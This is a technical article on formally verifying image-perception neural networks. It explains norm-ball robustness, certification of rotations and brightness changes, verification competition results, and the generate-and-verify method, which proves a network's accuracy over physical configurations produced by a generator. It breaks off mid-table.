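# Formal verification of neural network perception against semantically meaningful properties

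## What it means to verify a perception network

Formal verification of neural network perception uses mathematical proof to establish how a network that interprets images behaves on every image in a stated set. A perception network turns a picture into a label such as "pedestrian", an estimate such as the distance to a lane marker, or a control action such as a steering angle. Engineers mostly assess these networks by running them on many pictures and counting the mistakes. A proof can cover infinitely many pictures at once, but only if the set of pictures can be described mathematically. Most published proofs describe the set by pixel values. A smaller line of research describes it by physical conditions, such as every view of the road from a car between one and three metres from the marker, and obtains the pictures from a second neural network trained to generate them. Researchers call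 properties defined by physical conditions semantically meaningful.

People have proved properties of programs since at least 1949, when Alan Turing published a proof that a short program computes factorials (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). A neural network is also a program, and its individual steps are unusually simple.

### From tests to proofs

A neural network is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$. For a classifier of 28 × 28 greyscale images, the input is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the output is one score for each possible label. The network computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, very often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$.

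A specification names a set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs. The verification problem, in the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, is to show that

$$\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{X}\;\Rightarrow\; f(\mathbf{x})\in\mathcal{Y}.$$

If $\mathcal{X}$ holds images that a camera took two metres from a lane marker, $\mathcal{Y}$ might be the interval from 1.75 to 2.25 metres.

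Testing picks finitely many members of $\mathcal{X}$ and checks each one. How much this can miss is visible even in a tiny network that Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, uses as an example. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1+0.2x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1+1.13x_2),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1-1.03x_2),$$

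$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.24h_1+0.84h_2+0.97h_3+0.07.$$

This function's purpose is hard to guess from its weights. Bollig lists three outputs: $f(3,2)=3.049$, $f(4,9)=9.026$ and $f(4,93)=92.79$. Each is within 0.25 of the larger input. At $(10,0)$, however, the unit $h_2$ switches off and the output is 10.853, which is 0.853 above the larger input. A tester who checked only the three listed points might wrongly conclude that the network always computes the maximum to within 0.25.

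On a smaller set of inputs the tester's guess is true, and one can prove it by hand. Let $\mathcal{X}$ contain every pair with both numbers between 1 and 10. There $-0.1x_1+1.13x_2$ never falls below 0.13, so $h_2$ stays on, and the network reduces to two linear formulas:

$$f=\begin{cases}-0.0048x_1+0.9972x_2+0.07 & \text{if } x_2\ge x_1,\\ \phantom{-}0.9943x_1-0.0019x_2+0.07 & \text{if } x_1\ge x_2.\end{cases}$$

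Subtracting the larger input from each formula gives the error. The error is linear within each case, so its extreme values, −0.006 and 0.0624, occur at the corners of the region. The output therefore lies within 0.07 of the maximum for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. A verifier automates this kind of reasoning for much larger networks, where each additional ReLU can double the number of linear cases.

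### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample (a concrete input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$), or "unknown". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) follows a common convention and states the problem in reverse, as a search for an input that meets the input condition and produces an *unsafe* output. Tools built on that convention can mislead newcomers because they print "unsat" when the property is proved, meaning no such input exists, and "sat" when they find a violation.

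A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to give only genuine counterexamples, whereas Liu and colleagues place that requirement under completeness. Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, a sound but incomplete solver may print "violated" for a true property, so a reader has to check whether the verdict comes with an actual input that violates it. Here, a "violated" verdict without such an input counts as "unknown".

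An "unknown" result reflects the limits of the verifier's reasoning, as Bollig's network illustrates. Suppose we want to prove that $f\le 11$ whenever both inputs lie between 1 and 10. The property is true, since the largest output on that set is about 10.04. A fast verifier might bound each hidden unit separately, finding that $h_1$ is at most 5.3, $h_2$ at most 11.2 and $h_3$ at most 9.27. Combined with their weights, these bounds allow an output as high as 19.74. The resulting range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every value the network can produce and many that it cannot. Here, $h_2$ peaks at $(1,10)$, where $h_3$ is zero, and no input brings both to their limits. The verifier can only return "unknown", because it cannot rule out an output above 11 and has no input that produces one.

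In practice, verifiers often fail to prove properties that are true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of an annual competition in which the organisers run every team's verifier on the same problems. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries one family of quick bounds, proved only 544. If the winner's proofs are right, SuperSimple failed to prove at least 1,438 true properties.

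The competition's scoring shows how heavily the field weighs soundness. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Not every entry is designed to be sound. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports a property as proved if no violation falls within the estimated range. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Verifiers also have ordinary software bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one such answer.

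Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds at almost every step. An input very close to the boundary of a property may therefore violate it in one software environment and satisfy it in another. For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed one environment for checking counterexamples and separately classified those that succeeded only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. This makes the contest reproducible, but it doesn't establish what a proof over the real numbers guarantees about the network running on a particular chip.

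### Norm balls and local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most is robustness to small changes in a given image. They start from an image $\mathbf{x}_0$ and take as $\mathcal{X}$ the norm ball around it, the set of all images within a fixed pixel distance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{X}=\{\mathbf{x}:\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_0\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. With the common choice $p=\infty$, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel, so the "ball" is a box in which each pixel may independently move up or down by up to $\epsilon$. Local robustness means that the output stays the same, or nearly the same, throughout the ball.

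A toy classifier takes two-pixel images and answers "left" when the left pixel is brighter and "right" when the right one is. It labels $\mathbf{x}_0=(0.6,\,0.2)$ "left". With $\epsilon=0.1$, the left pixel cannot fall below 0.5 and the right pixel cannot rise above 0.3, so every image in the ball gets the same label, which proves local robustness. The same argument works for any radius below 0.2. With $\epsilon=0.25$, the ball contains a counterexample, $(0.35,\,0.45)$, which the classifier labels "right".

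Albarghouthi's worked specification has the same form on a realistic scale. It takes a handwritten digit of 784 pixels and lets each pixel change by at most 0.1. The ball of allowed images contains slightly brighter and slightly darker copies of the digit, and copies with any pattern of faint speckle. It excludes a copy with a single white dot on the black background, because the dot changes a few pixels by almost 1. It also generally excludes the same digit moved one pixel to the side, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

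Verifying even these small sets takes a lot of computation. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks whose makers trained them specifically to make robustness easier to prove. The networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% at $\epsilon=2/255$, which is two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. It reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 658 images. A network of the same design, trained and checked at $\epsilon=8/255$, had an accuracy of 57.19% and a certified share of 35.49%.

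Suppose such a proof exists for a photograph of a man in a dark coat beside a kerb. The next day the camera records a woman in a yellow jacket, further to the left and in stronger sunlight. Thousands of pixels differ from the first photograph by far more than $8/255$, so the new image lies outside the ball and the theorem does not guarantee that the network will recognise her. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) make the general objection that local robustness limits how much small perturbations of fixed images can change the output, but does not show which kinds of image the network is likely to handle correctly.

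Local robustness does not always require correct labels, even inside the ball. The definition in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) requires only that the perturbed image and the original receive the same label, so a network that labels every image "empty road" satisfies it. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying the desired label in $\mathcal{Y}$, but then someone has to supply the correct label for every central image.

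Adding more balls until they cover the whole input space doesn't help either. Boxes of the size in Albarghouthi's example divide each pixel's range into five parts, so covering the space of 28 × 28 images takes $5^{784}$ of them, or about $10^{548}$. Nearly all would be useless because, as Albarghouthi points out, most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise with no correct label.

### Networks that produce images

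Pictures that a camera could plausibly take make up a tiny part of that space. Generative models are neural networks that learn from examples to turn a short list of numbers into images that resemble such pictures.

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The latent variables come to represent whatever is useful for reconstruction, rather than meanings chosen in advance. After training, the decoder can be used alone as a generator that turns new latent values into new images.

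In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent variable instead of a single value, and the decoder works from a random draw from these distributions. Training adds a penalty that keeps the distributions close to a fixed reference distribution, so it is reasonable to expect a plausible image from latent values drawn from the reference. In a conditional variational autoencoder, both networks also receive a label $c$ that describes the picture. Serrano and colleagues use the car's distance from the lane marker and its angle to it as $c$, and let the latent variables represent any variation they do not know how to define or do not wish to define. One can then fix $c$, with the distance at two metres for example, and vary the latent values to obtain different pictures from the same position.

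A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder, only a generator that turns random numbers into an image and a discriminator that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more errors. A conditional GAN also uses a label. The 2026 competition included a set of verification problems that Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak designed around such networks. Their generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four random numbers for the surroundings, and produces a 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixel image of the view from a car. Their discriminator returns a predicted distance along with its real-or-fake score, and the specification requires the prediction to stay close to the input distance. The input set for the proof has five dimensions, whereas a set of 32 × 32 images would have at least 1,024.

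A range of latent values is usually harder to interpret than a range of distances. One of the four random numbers might affect the light, the road surface, or a mixture of the two that has no name. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) concludes that if the latent variables in a learned model of this kind have no physical meaning, it is unclear which conditions a guarantee over a set of their values covers.

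### No formula for a pedestrian

The specification we want is that the network outputs "pedestrian" for every image that contains a pedestrian. It would be simpler to write this directly, without a generator. The logical form is the same as before and $\mathcal{Y}$ is easy to define, but $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, is hard to define.

In some applications $\mathcal{X}$ is easy to specify. A much-studied family of networks advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and its five inputs describe the states of the two aircraft. Albarghouthi quotes one of its properties: if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and the network's own aircraft is fast, then the score for "do nothing" stays below a threshold. (The network takes the action with the lowest score.) An aviation expert can read the condition and dispute it, because each number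 in it is a quantity that pilots use. In an image of a street, however, the brightness of the pixel in row 12, column 7 has no fixed relation to anything in the street. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for this separation between the objects people reason about and the vectors a network receives.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that no one can specify a property such as "contains a pedestrian" in a form that a verifier could analyse. A formula over pixels would have to accept people of any build, clothing and posture, near or far, half hidden by a parked van, at noon and in rain at night. It would also have to reject lamp posts and, presumably, life-size advertisements showing people. Turing could prove his factorial program correct because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial, but engineers use neural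 networks for vision exactly where no such definition is available. Anyone who did write one could apply it directly to the camera's images and, as Bollig remarks, would probably no longer need the network.

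## What makes a property semantically meaningful

A specification can state that "the car is between one and three metres from the lane marker" without defining a lane marker in pixels. An engineer can read and dispute this condition, but the difficulty moves to the step that turns it into images.

A specification is semantically meaningful if it meets two conditions. First, every variable it ranges over names a condition in the world, such as a distance, a heading or the strength of the light, so that a person can tell what a value stands for without looking at an image. Second, there is a known correct output for every combination of values in the stated range. Let $B$ be the set of conditions, $g$ the function that turns a condition $c$ into an image, $t(c)$ the correct output and $\tau$ a tolerance. The property is then

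$$\forall c\in B:\quad |f(g(c))-t(c)|\le\tau.$$

For a classifier, the requirement becomes $f(g(c))=t(c)$.

Serrano and colleagues describe lane-marker conditions as $c=(d,\theta)$, for distance and angle, which together form a configuration space. The correct output is $d$, with a tolerance of 0.25 metres in their first experiment. Nobody has to label images during verification, because the answer is one of the variables. A counterexample is also easy to read because it is a pair of numbers, such as 2.9 metres and 0.15 radians, whereas a counterexample to local robustness is a long list of pixel values that someone has to display and look at. A program can use the pair directly, for instance to generate more training images near that position.

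The definition covers only how a property is stated. A specification can meet both conditions even if $g$ generates unrealistic images. The theorem is then clear, but it applies to images that no camera would take. A later section addresses the separate question of how well generated images match real ones.

### The inputs described and the output required

Researchers tend to call a property semantic because of the inputs it describes, regardless of what it requires of the output, and they disagree about which inputs qualify. *OccRob* (2023), which presents a verifier for partly covered images, classifies norm balls as non-semantic and changes in brightness, contrast and rotation as semantic. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) puts brightness and contrast in the simplest class with pixel noise, and reserves "semantic-level" for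 rotation and more complex changes, including weather filters, artistic styles and closing a person's eyes. Under either usage, a property can describe its inputs well in physical terms and still require something useless of the output.

Invariance requires the output to stay the same across the set. This suits classifying a stop sign in varying light, because the correct label does not change, but it does not suit estimating a distance that varies across the set. If the true distance ranges from one to three metres, a network that always outputs two metres satisfies invariance despite being wrong by a metre at both ends, and a perfectly accurate network violates it. Accuracy requires the output to follow the true value, as in the formula above. If the correct label is the same throughout the set and the network classifies at least one member correctly, proving invariance also proves accuracy.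 People who verify classifiers can therefore start from a correctly classified photograph and prove only that the label does not change.

A network can meet an accuracy tolerance of 0.25 metres and still estimate 1.8 metres for one frame and 2.2 for the next, although the true distance stays close to two metres. Neither invariance nor accuracy amounts to safety of the whole vehicle, which depends on where the vehicle goes over time. Suppose a controller tries to hold the wheel 0.2 metres inside the lane marker and relies on estimates that are always within 0.25 metres. The wheel could be five centimetres over the line while every estimate satisfies the specification. Conversely, an error of half a metre may do no harm when the marker is three metres away. A safety proof also needs a model of the steering and of how each action changes the next image, which a later section on control loops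 covers. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Certified geometric robustness* for networks that detect runways during landing, where robustness is one of several safety properties that the system has to satisfy.

### Five kinds of property

The kinds of property in use differ in what varies, how that variation produces an image, and where the correct output comes from. The table lists them from closest to pixels to furthest.

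| Kind of property | What varies | How an image results | Source of the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Every pixel, independently | Small changes to a given photograph | The photograph's label |
| Transformation with a formula | Rotation angle, brightness, hue | The formula, applied to a given photograph | The photograph's label, if the change preserves it |
| Physical configuration | Distance, heading | A generator or other model of the camera | The configuration itself |
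| Learned variation | Latent variables for snow or fog | A generator that alters a given photograph | The photograph's label, if the change preserves it |
| Concept stated in words | Strength of an attribute such as "triangular" | Sometimes no image at all | A person's judgement |

Greater distance from pixels does not bring a better specification. Physical configurations are the only kind here in which the specification itself can supply the right answer. All the others need a person to label something, and all but the norm ball explicitly depend on knowing how far a change can go before the label stops being right. (Norm balls depend on this too, but people usually keep them small enough to ignore it.)

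Learned variation is used for changes that nobody has a formula for, such as snow on a street sign. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori et al., 2022) trains a generator on data to produce such changes, then requires the classifier to label correctly every image generated from latent values within a radius $\delta$. The generator multiplies the latent values by a spread that it computes separately for each photograph, so $\delta$ does not correspond to a fixed depth of snow and may allow a blizzard in one picture but only a dusting in another.

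*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague et al., 2026) uses text prompts to specify a change. A vision-language model maps images and phrases to vectors in a shared space and chooses the label whose vector is closest to the image's. The method shifts the vector of a gyoza image towards "triangular gyoza" and calculates exactly where the label changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa".

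The network may not have made a mistake. Shape largely distinguishes a samosa in a photograph, and a sufficiently triangular gyoza might fool a person too. In the same work, shifting the picture towards "a soft photo of gyoza" changes the label at 0.63 to "dumplings", which gyoza are. The calculation locates the switch precisely, but no $t(c)$ defines where the label should change, and "0.77 triangular" has no meaning outside the model's own vectors. This property therefore fails both conditions in the definition, although it is the only one of the five that people can state in ordinary English. A later section covers other specifications, which use separate networks to define concepts.

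### Certifying transformations that have a formula

Rotation, brightness and hue are the best-understood step beyond norm balls. The earlier two-pixel classifier, which answers "left" when the left pixel is brighter, shows what a formula adds. For the image $(0.6,\,0.2)$, local robustness fails once the radius reaches 0.2, because the left pixel can darken while the right one brightens. A brightness change adds the same amount $b$ to both pixels and clips the results to between 0 and 1. The left pixel therefore stays brighter for every $b$ strictly between −0.6 and 0.6, a range three times as wide.

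A verifier benefits from this only if its input is $b$ and not the pixels. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, arrange this by writing the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. For a fixed photograph $x$, a brightness change $b$ and a contrast change $k$, the layer is

$$g_x(b,k)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+k)x+b\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+k)x+b-1\big).$$

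The subtraction caps the value at 1. The expression inside each ReLU is linear in $b$ and $k$, so the transformation has the same form as any other part of the network. An existing verifier can therefore analyse $f\circ g_x$ as a network with two inputs. A norm ball is the special case with one parameter per pixel. Hue changes can be encoded the same way, because the red, green and blue values are piecewise linear functions of the position on the colour wheel.

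The extra layer greatly increases the hue change that can be certified. For a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues first converted the permitted hue change into a range of pixel values and gave that range to an ordinary verifier. Over 200 test images, this certified an average hue change of about 0.2° on the 360° colour wheel, or 1.7° if each pixel had its own range. Adding the layer raised the average to 21°, and splitting the range of hues into parts and verifying each separately raised it to 58°. A grid search over hues found misclassifications at 87° on average, so the true average limit lies between 58° and 87°.

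For shifts by whole pixels, Mohapatra and colleagues simply try every value. Angles form a continuous range, so they need a proof.

Rotation is harder to verify than colour because each pixel's value depends on the angle in a very nonlinear way. The verification method can also be an obstacle. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. For example, the average of a vertical bar and a horizontal bar is a cross. If some averages belong to another class, a single pass can't certify the full range of rotation for a network that classifies those averages correctly, even if the network also classifies every rotated image correctly, so the range has to be split. Using half-degree intervals, each divided into 100 parts that share one set of linear bounds, they certified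 an average rotation of 46.2° for a network that reads MNIST's handwritten digits and 10.7° for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The grid search succeeded at 51.4° and 30.8° respectively. Without splitting, they certified 0.6° and 0.008°.

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked the looseness at its source. A rotated pixel usually lands between the points of the original grid, so its value is a blend of the four nearest pixels. If a verifier bounds each step of this calculation separately, the slack accumulates. Their system, DeepG, treats the calculation as a single function of the angle and encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines. Their worked example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the image turns by an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians:

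1. DeepG samples the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, where the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the line that stays at or below all five points and lies closest to them on average. It is $1.07-0.90\varphi$.
2. This line is not yet a valid lower bound. At $\varphi=0$ it gives 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1. DeepG uses a limit on how fast the value can change between samples to prove that the line is never too high by more than 0.10 (a computed 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02).
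3. It lowers the line by that amount. The result, $0.97-0.90\varphi$, lies below the true value at every angle in the interval.

DeepG finds an upper line in the same way. Together, the lines for all pixels form an over-approximation of the rotated images. DeepG passes this over-approximation to an ordinary verifier.

On MNIST, Balunovic and colleagues' method, DeepG, certified 87.8% of the correctly classified test images for rotations of up to 30° in either direction, compared with 7.1% for the earlier method of bounding every step by an interval. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10°, the figures were 87.8% and 28.4%. When MNIST digits could change in size, angle, contrast and brightness together, DeepG certified only 34.0%. Trying 100 random combinations of these changes on each image caused no misclassifications, but random trials can miss failures, so about two thirds of the images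 remain undecided.

Later work removed much of that early slowness and looseness. Cohen and colleagues replaced the linear programming with a direct formula, and the step-by-step search for the worst violation with a fixed grid that a graphics processor evaluates all at once. In their tests on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the original DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and their version took 7.6, later reduced to 1.9 by using fewer samples. Both certified 65 of 100 images, and the network classifies 74 of the 100 correctly without rotation. On MNIST, cutting the 60° range into one-degree intervals instead of six-degree ones raised the count from 86 to 98, which is every digit the network classified correctly in the first place, so the twelve earlier failures were due to loose bounds rather than a fragile network. On TinyImageNet, a harder photo dataset, they certified 18% for rotations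 of up to 5°, with a network not trained for geometric robustness.

Faster verifiers also make it possible to train networks to be certifiable. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier that ran between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier ones and used it during training. They also report the first verification of geometric robustness for a network that drives a car. *DeepCert* (2021) uses the existing verifier Marabou to extend certification to "contextual" changes, such as blur.

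A rotation angle describes a condition in the world, roughly how far the camera has rolled about its own axis. The correct label is known as long as the transformation preserves it. A handwritten 6 turned by 180° is a 9, so a correct specification must limit the angles to a range that preserves the label.

Every theorem still starts from one photograph, and no rotation turns the man in the dark coat into the woman further along the kerb. Rotating a flat picture also differs from moving a camera through a scene, where near objects slide in front of far ones. Methods for camera motion in three dimensions come later. The method of Cohen and colleagues currently handles classifiers, but in their runway application, a detector also has to report where the runway is. Invariance would be the wrong requirement for that output, because the correct position turns with the picture.

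### Three hard cases

A latent variable with no known meaning fails the first condition, but it can still be harmless. In their second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added breaks of varying width to the lane marker and left the breaks out of the configuration space, so a latent variable $z$ had to account for them. Their specification ranges over both $c$ and $z$, and the correct output is still $d$, provided that changing $z$ never alters anything that $c$ fixes.

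To keep the view fixed while $z$ varied, as this proviso requires, Serrano and colleagues had to limit the capacity of the encoder, whose hidden layers ended up with just eight and two units. A larger encoder can presumably store some of the distance in $z$. The decoder might then draw a marker at 2.5 metres for a configuration that specifies 2, and the proof would compare the network's estimate with the wrong distance. If the separation does hold, an accuracy property can legitimately include "for every $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1", but someone has to look at the decoder's pictures to see what that range covers in the world. Here, looking was enough because $z$ visibly controlled the width of the break.

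A latent variable that changes two attributes at once can be more dangerous, even when both attributes have names. Yuan and colleagues give the example of blending between two generated faces that look in different directions, where the person's gender may also change along the way. Suppose a face recognition network must give the same identity as the head turns. If the picture shows a different person halfway through, the specification requires the network to make an error. The same blend is harmless for a network that only has to detect whether a face is present. Whether a mixed latent is acceptable therefore depends on $t$ and can't be settled by inspecting the generator alone. Mixing attributes also makes failures harder to diagnose, since a counterexample doesn't show which attribute caused it.

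Yuan and colleagues respond by requiring independence, meaning that each direction in the latent space changes only one attribute, and continuity, meaning that the attribute changes gradually along that direction. They find the directions by analyzing mathematically how the generator's output responds to small changes in its input. These directions are at right angles to one another, so a step along one includes no step along another. I would not take this as a guarantee that each direction matches exactly one attribute a person would name. Checking that still requires looking at the images.

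The last case is an image so degraded that people dispute the correct label or can't give one. A physical configuration always has a correct answer, because the marker is two metres away even if its paint has worn off completely. But if the worn marker produces the same blank image at one metre and at three, a network must give the same estimate for both, and no estimate is within 0.25 metres of both distances. In general, if $g(c_1)=g(c_2)$ while $t(c_1)$ and $t(c_2)$ differ by more than $2\tau$, no network can satisfy the specification. Formula-based transformations have the same problem. In the colour model that Mohapatra and colleagues use, full lightness turns every photograph white, so a classifier can't keep "cat" for one photograph and "dog" for another over the whole range of lightness.

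A faulty specification can be hard to detect. Wu and colleagues recommend examining each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If half of all observers can't read the sign in the picture, the specification may be at fault. But when an input's meaning changes and the network's answer doesn't, a check for invariance produces no counterexample. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that alters a handwritten digit until its meaning changes while the network's answer stays the same. When accuracy was measured against the digits' new meanings, the attack could reduce networks trained or certified for robustness in norm balls to the level of random guessing. A proof of invariance over a set that includes such digits would certify the network's wrong answers.

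Specification writers can exclude the doubtful images by narrowing the range, or let the network answer "not visible" and count that as acceptable. Either way, they have to decide at what point the images stop being legible. For a physical variable, the limit might be a visibility of 40 metres in fog, which other people can check and dispute, whereas a limit on a latent variable is a number that applies to only one generator.

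## The generate-and-verify pipeline

In a method they call Generate and Verify, Serrano and colleagues train a neural network to stand in for the camera by turning conditions into images. A verifier can then analyse this network together with the perception network. Cai, Fan and Bak, who later used the same idea for control systems, explain that a stand-in is necessary because nobody knows how to describe mathematically which images are possible in the real world when a system is in a given state.

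### Building the combined network

The first step is to choose a configuration space, here the pairs $c=(d,\theta)$ of distance and angle to the lane marker. Negative distances mean the car is to the left. Anything else that affects the image must either stay constant or become a latent variable.

The next step is to collect images labelled with their configurations. Serrano and colleagues took theirs from AirSim, a simulator for cars and drones. The simulator sets the camera's exact position, so the labels require no manual work and contain no measurement error. The training set had 10,000 greyscale images of 16 × 16 pixels. Each image has 256 brightness values, about a third as many as a handwritten digit from MNIST.

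A decoder, $G$, was trained on these pairs to generate the image for a given distance and angle. The first experiment needed no encoder, since every training image already came with its distance and angle. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the decoder's image and the simulator's image for the same configuration. The simulator's camera had turned in fixed steps, and the decoder filled in the angles between them, which testing on the collected images could not have covered.

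The decoder's images reached a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.823. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the scene. The best colour model in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* also scored 0.823, but on 32 × 32 pixel views of a vehicle approaching an obstacle, where an earlier GAN with over a hundred times as many parameters scored 0.489. The same score is probably less impressive on a 16 × 16 picture of a lane marker. A later section discusses what such scores imply for real images.

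The perception network, $P$, takes an image and estimates $d$. Feeding the decoder's output into $P$ gives a combined network, $P\circ G$, that takes a distance and an angle and returns the estimate of $d$. The image is now an intermediate layer of 256 values, so the verifier searches a two-dimensional rectangle of distances and angles instead of a 256-dimensional space.

That rectangle is still too large to verify all at once, so Serrano and colleagues cut it into a grid of cells, $B_1, B_2, \dots$, and passed each to the verifier as a separate problem. They used dReal, a solver for formulas with smooth nonlinear functions. The next section describes how it works.

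### Correctness relative to a generator

For each cell $B_i$ the verifier tries to prove

$$\forall c\in B_i:\quad |P(G(c))-d(c)|<\varepsilon,$$

where $d(c)$ is the distance in the configuration $c$ and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. This is the accuracy property of the previous section, with $P$, $G$ and $\varepsilon$ in place of $f$, $g$ and $\tau$. When it holds, the perception network is correct relative to the generator on that cell.

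Serrano and colleagues call this notion global, in contrast to local robustness, because it is not defined around an individual photograph. If every cell in the grid passes, the network is within tolerance on every image the decoder can produce from the configuration space. Fijalkow and Gupta had already used generators to specify global robustness in 2019, but they relied on sampling, whereas Serrano and colleagues sought proofs.

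The theorem holds only relative to a particular generator, because $G$ appears in the formula. A second decoder trained on the same 10,000 images from different random starting weights will produce slightly different pictures, and none of the old proofs will apply to them, even though the perception network has not changed. The later paper *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which applies the idea to an aircraft taxiing along a runway, likewise claims guarantees only for the observations that its generator approximates.

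The set of images is also smaller than the word "global" might suggest, because a decoder without latent variables produces exactly one image for each configuration. Together, these images form a two-dimensional surface in the 256-dimensional image space, and an image with slight sensor noise generally lies off that surface. A network could therefore be correct on every generated image and still fail when a few pixels change imperceptibly. Robustness to such changes doesn't imply correctness on the generated images either. The taxiing paper lists combining physical variation with pixel noise as future work.

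Properties of this form have since become standard test problems. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) already included a set built by Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak, in which a network must recover the distance at which a generator depicted a vehicle. That network is the discriminator trained alongside the generator, so a proof mainly shows that the two networks are consistent about the vehicle's distance. The competition's 2026 edition had 21 such problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools each proved 8 of the properties and refuted 12.

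SobolBox, which estimates a network's range from samples, claimed 9 proofs on the same problems, found 10 counterexamples and received two penalties. The totals suggest that it declared two properties true when other tools had found violations. It seems to have missed these failures even though the problems have only five input dimensions and small ranges, which should suit sampling.

### How a proof map arises

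Serrano and colleagues colour each cell by its result to make what they call a proof map, with distance and angle as its axes. Blue cells are proved, red cells contain a counterexample and purple cells are unknown.

An invented system with a single pixel shows where the colours come from. The car is at a distance $d$ of between 1 and 3 metres from the marker. The generator sets the pixel's brightness to $d/4$, capped at 0.65, as though the marker left the picture at 2.6 metres. The perception network multiplies the brightness by 4, so its estimate of the distance is $\min(d,\,2.6)$. The tolerance is 0.25 metres. A quick verifier tries a few points and, if none fails, computes the range of the estimate and the range of the true distance separately and compares the two.

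With four cells, each half a metre wide, the verifier finds that both the estimate and the distance lie between 1 and 1.5 in the first cell. These bounds don't record that the two are equal, so they allow an error of 0.5, and the verifier returns "unknown". It does the same for the next two cells. In the last cell it tests $d=3$, gets an estimate of 2.6 and reports a counterexample.

With ten cells of 0.2 metres, the two ranges can differ by at most 0.2 metres in each of the first eight cells. This is within the tolerance, so those cells turn blue. The ninth cell, from 2.6 to 2.8 metres, also turns blue because the estimate stays at 2.6 metres and is off by at most 0.2. The tenth cell is red because the property fails at 3 metres, even though it holds for every state in the cell below 2.85 metres.

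*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "loose" and "mixed" for these two kinds of cell. A cell is loose if the property has the same truth value throughout but the verifier's bounds are too wide to establish it, like the first three large cells above. A cell is mixed if it contains both good and bad states. Splitting a loose cell can produce a proof, but splitting a mixed one always leaves a smaller mixed cell at the boundary, so a red border remains at any resolution.

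### The first experiment

Serrano and colleagues divided the lane-marker space into 20 × 20 cells and required estimates accurate to within 0.25 metres. Their second experiment added breaks in the marker.

| | Unbroken marker | Marker with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | distance, angle | distance, angle, one latent |
| Tolerance | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Cells | 400 | 242 |
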